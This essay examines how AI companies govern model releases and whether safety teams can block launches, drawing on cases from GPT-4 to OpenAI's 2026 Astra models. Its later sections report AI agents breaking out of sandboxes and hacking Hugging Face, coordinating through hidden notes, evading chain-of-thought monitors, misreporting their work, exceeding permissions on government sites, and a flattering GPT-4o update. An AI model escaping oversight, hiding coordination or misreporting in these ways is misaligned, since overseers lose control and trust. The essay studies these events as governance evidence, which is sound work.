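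These councils have a right of approval, which looks stronger than the SAG's position. But their members work within Google and senior executives have led them, so one part of management is giving approval to another. Google's top executives could presumably change a council's membership or its decision.

Meta's framework of February 2025 left the release decision to "a leadership team". Research and product staff first reviewed the risk assessment, with other specialists as necessary. The leadership team could then ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release. Meta also promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk level if the company could not reduce the danger. The reviewers could be consulted or make recommendations, but Meta gave no safety team the right to block a launch.

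xAI used test scores to make some of the decisions that other companies assign to people. Its framework of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and to lie in less than half the cases on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to be dishonest. A chief executive cannot argue with a fixed score, but the threshold can be set so leniently that almost any model passes. The company also planned to name a "risk owner" responsible for reducing each main danger, but did not give these people an explicit right to stop a release, which puts them near the bottom of the ladder of authority.

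| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who appoints them | Who can amend the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or a delegate | Board; the SSC can halt a launch | Management appoints the SAG; the SSC consists of directors of the nonprofit | Management, after a SAG recommendation; it cannot cancel the attorneys general's terms alone |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if the case rests partly on marginal risk | Board | Company leadership chooses the officer; the trust elects some directors | Board, after consulting the trust (2024 procedure) |
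| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance council | Presumably Google's top management | Presumably management | Presumably management |
| Meta (2025) | Research, product and specialist reviewers | A leadership team | Presumably the chief executive or board | Presumably management | Presumably management |
| xAI (2025) | No clear role; planned risk owners | Not specified, apart from required test scores | Not specified | Presumably management | Presumably management |

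Only OpenAI and Anthropic clearly give the power to stop a model's release to a body the chief executive does not control, and in both cases that body is made up of directors or trustees. None of the five companies gives a veto to the staff who do the safety work.

### Why written rules might bind

A written rule changes the default, so that a safety team no longer has to persuade management to delay a launch. Management instead has to overrule an established procedure, and somebody has to put their name to the decision. Even a right to make recommendations helps a little, because the chief executive then has a written warning on file that journalists or a court might later see.

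OpenAI's rules seem to have had some effect in two cases. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, it used its framework to guide how it strengthened safeguards and expanded tests. The larger case came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused part of its training. Fortune reported that an internal policy document had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold so that it had time to work out further safeguards. OpenAI says that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

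People who wanted a pause could point to a promise the company had already made, which must have made their case easier. It is hard to tell how much easier, because the pause came so soon after the Hugging Face incident. A clearer test would be a pause that the rules required when the company had suffered no embarrassment and a competitor was about to launch.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own published framework. For companies that spend billions of dollars on chips, the fine matters less than the accompanying investigation and publicity. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the document with this legal status. Its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as going beyond current legal requirements in places, so breaking that promise might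 not lead to a fine.

Anthropic's change of policy is also evidence that written rules can constrain a company. If management could have ignored the old promise without consequence, it would have had little reason to remove it and accept the criticism that followed. Williams and Freund's account of the incentives supports this, since nobody would have a reason to avoid declaring a threshold crossed if the rule had no effect.

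### Why management can escape them

But Anthropic did remove the promise. A company facing an inconvenient rule can obey it, break it or amend it, and management will usually compare the costs. Suppose obeying a rule would delay a launch by a month and lose the company $300 million in sales. Breaking the rule openly might cost $1 billion through lawsuits, lost customers and resignations, but if amending it first would cost only $100 million in bad publicity, management will amend it. The rule would then protect the public only when obeying it cost the company less than $100 million, however much an open breach would cost.

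A rule's strength therefore depends on how hard it is to change. OpenAI's management can rewrite the Preparedness Framework by the same procedure it uses for releases. The company can also lower its requirements without rewriting the framework if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

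Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy is somewhat harder to use, at least in the 2024 version. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, but the board had to approve them after consulting the trust. The company still dropped its central promise in 2026. The current policy is version 3.4, which implies four more revisions between the overhaul and July 8, 2026. Frequent revisions can be a sign of care, because models change quickly and last year's rules may no longer make sense, but they also make it hard for outsiders to know which promises will still exist when a dangerous model arrives.

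The attorneys general's terms are much harder for OpenAI's management to escape. The operating company's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission in safety matters, and OpenAI agreed to this rule in a signed document with the state of California. Of these arrangements, the rule is probably the best evidence of a real limit on a chief executive. However, it protects the authority of directors, and a company with a powerful board can still have a weak safety team.

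Directors also depend on others for information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the SSC has formal authority to halt a launch, but its members cannot do much with it if they do not know what the tests found. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, but neither of the company's frameworks expressly requires management to tell the committee when it rejects a SAG recommendation. Such a requirement would give the people who understand the test results a regular route to the committee. As things stand, the SSC might hear of a serious disagreement only if somebody at OpenAI decides to raise it or a member thinks to ask.

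## Launches that went ahead despite safety objections or shortened tests

Directors who rely on management to tell them about safety disputes can miss a clear breach of the rules. This reportedly happened to OpenAI's board in 2022, when Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public before a joint safety board had approved it.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the board's procedures date to 2021 and that the two companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product.

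In 2022, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard from colleagues that Microsoft lacked the safety board's approval for the test. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw replied that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

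Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but later ones support it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, also describes a test of GPT-4 in India without approval, and adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about it. In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said GPT-4 had run in India before the safety board reviewed it, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The missing approval is therefore fairly well established, but it is less clear whether Altman knew beforehand. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz interprets Hagey's reporting as showing that Altman allowed the test, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that he did not tell the directors.

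Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had complained about Microsoft's chatbot months before February 2023, when the bot, calling itself Sydney, declared its love to a New York Times columnist. The complaints exposed the bot's bad behaviour but not the alleged lack of approval for its release. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, maintained that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release, according to Semafor. Outsiders learned of the alleged breach 16 months after the Sydney incident, and only because Kokotajlo had refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, which he expected to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million.

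The case is hard to use as evidence about OpenAI's own safety staff because Microsoft ran the test. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The board's reported response is better evidence of its authority than the breach is. A partner might start a test without permission through carelessness, but a board with real authority would probably have made Microsoft stop until the board had finished its review.

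Hagey's reporting includes two more incidents involving the same safety board. In one, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one of them.

The other incident concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version from late 2023. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey identifies the model and adds that OpenAI's head lawyer denied giving this clearance. OpenAI's ordinary reporting on its models would not have revealed these details, which became public through a journalist's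 sources and a competitor's lawsuit.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a date its leaders had set in advance. The launch was the first major occasion to apply the company's Preparedness Framework. Two months later, the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported that testers had compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week, despite complaints from employees. The paper's three anonymous sources said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Sources for Fortune (2024) put the testing time at nine days, a difference that could easily come from when they started counting.

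OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI initially held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them. A member of the preparedness team told the Post anonymously that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed".

He also described how the team had prepared. In April, he had warned Murati and other leaders that time would be short, and they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the SAG, which advises management on releases, to expect little time to study the results.

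The fallback plan suggests the team had some influence, since management agreed beforehand to give up the newer version if the results were bad. But the team could affect only which version OpenAI launched on the chosen day. If a test had given a worrying result on the fifth day, the team would have had two days to repeat it, explain the result to the SAG and persuade management to switch versions. Switching would have helped only if the earlier version did not have the same fault. The SAG was in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's thesis jury.

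No one has reported that the tests found a serious danger or that the SAG advised against the launch. Employees had expected the model to pass. They objected to the schedule, and management kept it. The GPT-4o launch is therefore good evidence that the safety team could not change a launch date in spring 2024, but weak evidence of what would have happened if the team had found a serious danger. Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

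### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing people involved in the testing, reported that testing time at OpenAI had fallen further. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a drop from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. One of the Financial Times's sources, who was still working as a tester, called the new pace "reckless".

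When Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety practices and pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published four days after the Financial Times story. The new version relies heavily on automated tests, which take less time than studies with human experts, so part of the reduction in testing time could be a gain in efficiency.

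The comparison with GPT-4 also needs care because OpenAI released models much more often in 2025 than in 2023, and many were modest updates. A company that spends 26 weeks testing one model a year does as much testing as one that spends two weeks on each of 13 updates. However, some tests cannot be divided between updates. If experts need six weeks to find out whether a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work, a company that allows two weeks per update cannot complete that test for any of them, unless it runs the test separately on an earlier version.

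Even the six months of testing for GPT-4 probably overlapped with the Indian test, so users in India may have been talking to the model while OpenAI's evaluators were still testing it. The length of a testing period is of little use as an indicator unless outsiders also know whether the company kept the model from the public during that time and whether the testers could have asked for more time.

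### The update that flattered users

The fullest account of a disputed launch is OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. It explains how an update that OpenAI rolled out to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25 made the model sycophantic, or excessively eager to please. The model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

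OpenAI had changed several parts of the training at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, automated evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on small groups of users. Some of the experienced model designers who talked to it said it "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

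By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Writing on the day the account appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) said the biggest mistake was that OpenAI followed its automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic to the decision-makers. It estimates that a company has hundreds of signals to check before a release, and adds that testers find it hard to trust their sense that something is wrong because odd models are common during development. Since almost all the other results were good, the testers' impression that the model was "slightly off" was a weak argument for cancelling the launch.

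The testers were also model designers, not members of a safety team. OpenAI had safety evaluations that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It had used its evaluations of deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. So the staff who noticed the problem could give an opinion but had no established right to stop the update.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned tests for flattery and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. These changes formally give testers' doubts more weight. Better evidence that the rule works would be OpenAI later postponing a launch because testers disliked a model with excellent scores.

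Unusually, the public learned about the testers' doubts from OpenAI itself rather than from an employee leak. The company chose to explain its decision after the product failed in front of millions of people. The description of the warnings as mild also comes from OpenAI, and the testers have not published their own account.

### Missing and late safety reports

Companies usually release a major model with a system card or model card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. When the report is late, critics often suspect that the tests were late too. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, as CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI’s newest model release* describes. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a separate report. SplxAI, a security company, ran its own tests and found GPT-4.1 three times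 as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company called the first release experimental and said it had already tested the model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. The commentator Mowshowitz judges that Meta and xAI, and at times Google, have handled releases less responsibly than OpenAI, but he gives this as an overall impression and does not identify a specific objection that managers at those companies overruled.

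A late report is weak evidence about a safety team's authority because testing and publishing are separate jobs. OpenAI published the full system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after launch, but had done the main tests in May. A report may be late because lawyers want to edit it or because the people who ran the tests are already busy with the next model. If, to use invented figures, reports were late for 30 percent of launches at companies with strong safety teams and 40 percent at companies with weak ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.75, and a single late report should hardly change an outsider's opinion. The real rates for the two groups are also unlikely to be very far apart.

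The dates of the tests would be more useful than the safety report's publication date. If the main tests ended before launch, the company was merely slow to publish. If they took place after launch, management released the model without knowing the results, and the safety team cannot have had much control over the decision. Model cards seldom give enough dates for readers to check.

Musk, who runs xAI, testified in April 2026 that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). He was under hostile questioning and may have been confused by the term, but he would probably have recognised it if the cards regularly played a part in his launch decisions.

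### Why the known cases are a minimum

Companies have almost no reason to announce that they overruled a safety objection, though they have good reasons to announce that they are holding back a model, as OpenAI did in a blog post when it delayed Astra in August 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If a model launched over an objection works well, outsiders have no cause to ask whether anyone objected. They find out only if an insider talks, a court compels testimony, or the product fails badly enough that the company has to explain itself. Even a public failure may not be enough, since 16 months passed between Sydney's outburst and Kokotajlo's interview.

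Confidentiality agreements make leaks rarer. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees published an open letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, asking AI companies for a right to warn the public. They wrote that such agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who opposed the letter, replied that safety staff had always been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public as long as they did not share confidential information. But the details of launch disputes are nearly always confidential, so the freedom Achiam describes does little to make them public.

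Many employees would not know about an override. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided up that they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through.

Counts of known cases can mislead when people compare companies, because overrides are more likely to become public at some companies than at others. If two companies each overrule their safety teams 20 times, and an override has a 20 percent chance of becoming public at the first and a 5 percent chance at the second, outsiders would hear of four cases at the first and one at the second, on average. They would probably conclude that the second company listens to its safety team more. OpenAI has had a public boardroom fight, a group of outspoken former employees and a lawsuit in which executives testified under oath, so it would have a longer list of known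 cases than its rivals even if they all behaved alike.

The count is a lower limit only for cases that outsiders can confirm, since allegations may also be wrong or exaggerated. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the Indian test was the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in his New York Times interview, and that Microsoft denied it. Readers can fairly ask why critics with inside knowledge did not give more examples. Later testimony has strengthened that complaint but has not shown that such breaches were routine.

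### When management is right to overrule

A safety team's job is to look for danger, so it will sometimes object to models that turn out to be harmless. If it raises an alarm whenever it sees a 1 in 20 chance of serious trouble, about 19 of every 20 alarms will be false. Management must also consider how a delay would hurt users and the company. It may reasonably accept a small risk when the possible harm is limited and it can withdraw the product quickly. A small risk is much harder to justify for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because withdrawing it the next day might be too late.

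A leaked override also doesn't show how often management accepted the team's objections. Suppose a team objects to ten launches and management changes its plans for eight. Outsiders may hear about only one of the other two and conclude that the team is powerless, even though it won most of its disputes. A team that management never overrules could even be weaker, if its members have learned to object only when they expect to win.

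This defence works better for some of OpenAI's launches than for others. With the flattery update, the decision-makers had heard the testers' doubts and weighed them against other evidence. Their choice was wrong, but not absurd given what they knew. The test in India, however, reportedly began before the safety board had given any opinion, and with GPT-4 Turbo, Altman reportedly relied on a legal clearance that the head lawyer denied giving. Mowshowitz, who is harshly critical of Altman, thinks that releasing GPT-4 Turbo without the board's review was "not crazy" in itself. Campbell likewise told the court that the model in the Indian test did not pose a huge risk. She was concerned about the precedent, because a company that skips its review for a fairly harmless model may do the same with a dangerous one, and without the review it cannot reliably tell which kind it has.

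## OpenAI's delayed and cancelled Astra models in 2026

In 2024, OpenAI kept GPT-4o's launch date although some of its safety staff felt rushed. In 2026, it slowed the release of a flagship model, Astra, after its own tests produced alarming results, and that September it cancelled the next version shortly before its planned release. Both decisions could reflect a safety team with much more authority than in 2024, but OpenAI also had several other reasons to be careful at the time.

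| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models break out of a test environment and hack the company Hugging Face |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned run |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI designates Astra its first Critical model |
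| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first notice |
| September 25 | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models again |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### What OpenAI found and what it stopped

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in many well-protected systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems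 given only a general goal.

By September 1, the evidence was stronger. OpenAI had built a test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

The two-week training pause seems to have had a different origin. In August, OpenAI linked it to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results. But on September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident so it could harden its systems. Neither post gives a start date. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts this first halt in July. If that is right, the pause began before OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be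 Critical, so the framework's rule about Critical models cannot have triggered it. The rule better explains the restrictions on Astra from August 7, and perhaps the longer hold on the largest run, which was meant for future versions of Astra.

The September 3 release was also partial at first. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model immediately, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber tools for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported two days earlier.

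Less than three weeks later, on September 20, there was another escape. An agent in a sandbox, or isolated test environment, used a gap in the network filter to reach a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. On September 25, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models, and said it would not restart the affected training run.

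Three days after this second pause, the Wall Street Journal published Zeff (2026), *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less consistently honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to continuing tasks without asking users for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was not reliable enough to release safely.

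News organisations described this decision differently. The Associated Press called it a delay in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*; TheWrap called it a shelving in Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*; and AFP called it a cancellation in *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* instead reported that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model.

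OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 and turned to improving future models instead. For customers, this amounted to a delay, because they got GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, between two and seven weeks after they would have got GPT-6.1. Counting cancelled models therefore gives OpenAI's safety review more credit than counting weeks of delay.

### Five questions to ask about a delay

A delay is evidence of a safety team's authority only if the team's work helped to cause it. Five questions help to check this.

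- Who raised the concern? Management may have acted on a safety team's warning, or on a problem that everybody could already see.
- Did a written rule require the delay? If so, the rule may have worked without anyone having to win an argument.
- What did the delay cost? A company that ignores its safety team can still afford a delay that costs nothing.
- Could something else explain it? Companies also hold products back because of faults, bad publicity, politics or a shortage of chips.
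- Who announced it? A company that tells the story itself also chooses which reasons to give.

### The August slowdown

OpenAI attributes the Astra finding to internal evaluations and expert assessments. Its posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1 do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders cannot tell whether that group pressed for the restrictions or confirmed what management had already decided.

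The safety staff's role in the training pause is even less clear, because anyone could see that something was wrong once OpenAI's models had hacked another company. Fortune reported that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees apparently did not know about. The safety staff seem to have missed this problem.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a written rule applied to Astra. OpenAI still had some choice. On August 7 it knew only that Astra might be Critical, and it could have waited for more tests before restricting anything. Instead, it acted 25 days before formally designating the model. However, the framework refers to halting development, and OpenAI let some Astra training and testing continue in environments that met the new requirements.

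OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but did not do so in time. The old text required development to wait until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model, but did not specify them. Staff therefore had to work out the standard while a launch depended on it, which is a bad time to argue for a strict one. A safety team with more influence in 2025 might have had the update finished in time.

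The cost is hard to estimate because OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra. The model was released 27 days after the notice, but the delay may have been shorter: two weeks if OpenAI had originally aimed for August 20, and almost nothing if it had always aimed for early September. The training pause and the hold on the largest run probably cost more, although other projects could have used some of the idle chips. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face hack had probably taken between $4 million and $15 million of compute, which is little for OpenAI. The new monitoring is an additional, continuing expense.

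OpenAI also ended the delay with one safety problem unsolved. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. On the day of the release, OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. The company pointed out that these results came from tests where it had told the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules in general. That may well justify the launch, but if anyone on the safety team wanted to wait until the monitors worked better, they did not get their way.

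Several other causes could explain the slowdown, most obviously the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it cited the incident in its posts as a reason for the training pause.

Politics may have mattered too, since a company that slows down voluntarily can argue that it doesn't need a law to make it do so. The White House was designing a process for reviewing models before release, and one of its officials told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay. In Congress, lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Rep. Lieu's website.

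Axios noted that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. This could have pushed management either to launch or to hold back. Investors like new products and growing revenue, but another hacking scandal just before the sale could have cost far more than a delay of a few weeks.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested another cause. He told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that even more of its researchers would leave without a pause. If management slowed down partly to keep its staff, that would be evidence of real authority. The researchers would have influenced the decision because OpenAI could not easily replace them, regardless of their rights under the framework.

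OpenAI announced the slowdown itself. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. It probably is, but the breach makes it weak evidence of the safety team's influence.

### The decision on GPT-6.1

Safety staff had a clearer role in the September decision. Zeff and Beaumont both report that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and the head of safety systems explained the decision in public. Outsiders don't know whether anyone in management wanted to launch the model anyway. If the executives agreed as soon as they saw the test results, the researchers supplied the decisive information but did not have to overcome resistance.

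No published threshold clearly required OpenAI to drop the model. The Preparedness Framework deals with severe harm, and lying about having finished a task may fall far short of that. But after the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. On September 1, 2026, it had added that models with Astra's cyber abilities needed "a very high standard for alignment", since they could do damage even without a malicious user.

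OpenAI had cited respect for limits when it released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most aligned model to date. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56 percent of runs when its safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. Following Astra with a version that respected limits less would have been awkward. Jain said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", so OpenAI evidently had some standard. Without a published score, outsiders cannot tell how strict it was or by how much the model missed it.

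The loss is easier to judge than in August because there was a planned date. OpenAI gave up an October launch of a model that did some valuable work better than anything it was selling, and did so the day before its annual developer conference, an obvious occasion to present a new model. The loss was limited, though, because GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old and remained on sale. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of the Journal's article, adds that OpenAI would use the same base model for further research, so it did not waste all of the training. OpenAI also already expected its next models to be more capable, which made this one easier to skip.

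Other explanations also fit the timing. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, in one case taking freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) lists further incidents from the same period, including a breach of an Australian health statistics site and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. GPT-6.1's known fault was acting without permission, so launching it days later would have been hard to defend. Beaumont also notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

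The second training pause could also have contributed more directly. If engineers needed more training runs to correct GPT-6.1, the pause may have prevented them from starting those runs that week. Chips were also short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier in September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy demand for Astra. A company that cannot serve its existing customers loses less by postponing a model that would attract new ones.

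Commercial concerns could also explain the decision to reject GPT-6.1. Customers will complain if an assistant buys something without asking or falsely claims to have sent an invoice. Jain described the decision partly in these terms, citing a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. A product manager with no interest in AI safety might have rejected the model for the same faults. Product managers do not always catch such problems, as the flattering GPT-4o update showed, but the evidence against GPT-6.1 was much clearer because it did badly in tests designed to find these faults.

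It is unclear whether a source tipped off the Journal's reporter about the decision or OpenAI offered the story. Ray points out that OpenAI confirmed the decision publicly only after the article appeared, which makes it look like a leak. But the article included an interview with Jain, so OpenAI had taken part in it before publication.

These other explanations probably make the cancellation much weaker evidence of a strong safety team, as a rough calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose that a company with a strong team would hold back a model like GPT-6.1 in 8 cases out of 10. After a month like September 2026, a company with a weak team might do so in 5 out of 10, because of the incidents, the politics and the faults in the product. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, and someone who had thought strong and weak teams equally likely should now put the chance of a strong team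 at about 62 percent. If a company with a weak team would hold the model back in only 2 cases out of 10 in a quiet month, the ratio for that month would be 4 and the chance 80 percent.

Even so, GPT-6.1 is probably better evidence of the safety staff's influence than the August slowdown. Researchers reportedly raised the problem themselves, no numerical threshold forced the outcome, and OpenAI had a launch planned. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI published GPT-6.1's failing scores alongside GPT-6.2's, so that readers could see whether the later model met the standard or management relaxed it. OpenAI did describe its general precautions around the time GPT-6.2 came out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

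### Two earlier delays at OpenAI

OpenAI had already postponed a model for safety reasons in July 2025. About a week before the planned launch of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Altman announced that the team needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The researcher Aidan Clark explained, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model once people had copies.

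The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, also describes the postponement as indefinite, but OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, less than four weeks later. The delay cost OpenAI less revenue than delaying a flagship model would have, because OpenAI does not charge for downloads. Altman also had a strong reason to be careful whatever his safety team advised, because he could never recall the model once it was released. He announced the delay himself, and there is no outside account of the discussion, so the delay is weak evidence about who persuaded whom.

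The "adult mode" is even harder to interpret. OpenAI planned to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, but postponed the feature and eventually shelved it. Safety staff could have objected that the age checks would let some children through, but executives might equally have worried about the company's reputation or wanted the engineers for something more profitable. Because nearly every motive favoured shelving the feature, it is unclear which ones mattered, and the decision should hardly change anyone's view of OpenAI's safety team.

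### Anthropic's position that it did not need to pause

On August 14, 2026, four days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. According to Axios, Anthropic argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Axios called the contrast between the companies a "script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

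Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. They did not have to break out of a sandbox, because somebody had mistakenly given them internet access. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic found three such cases in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training. Other outlets do not seem to have confirmed these measures. If the account is correct, Anthropic slowed some of its work while maintaining that it did not need to pause its most capable models, and the two companies differed less than their announcements suggested.

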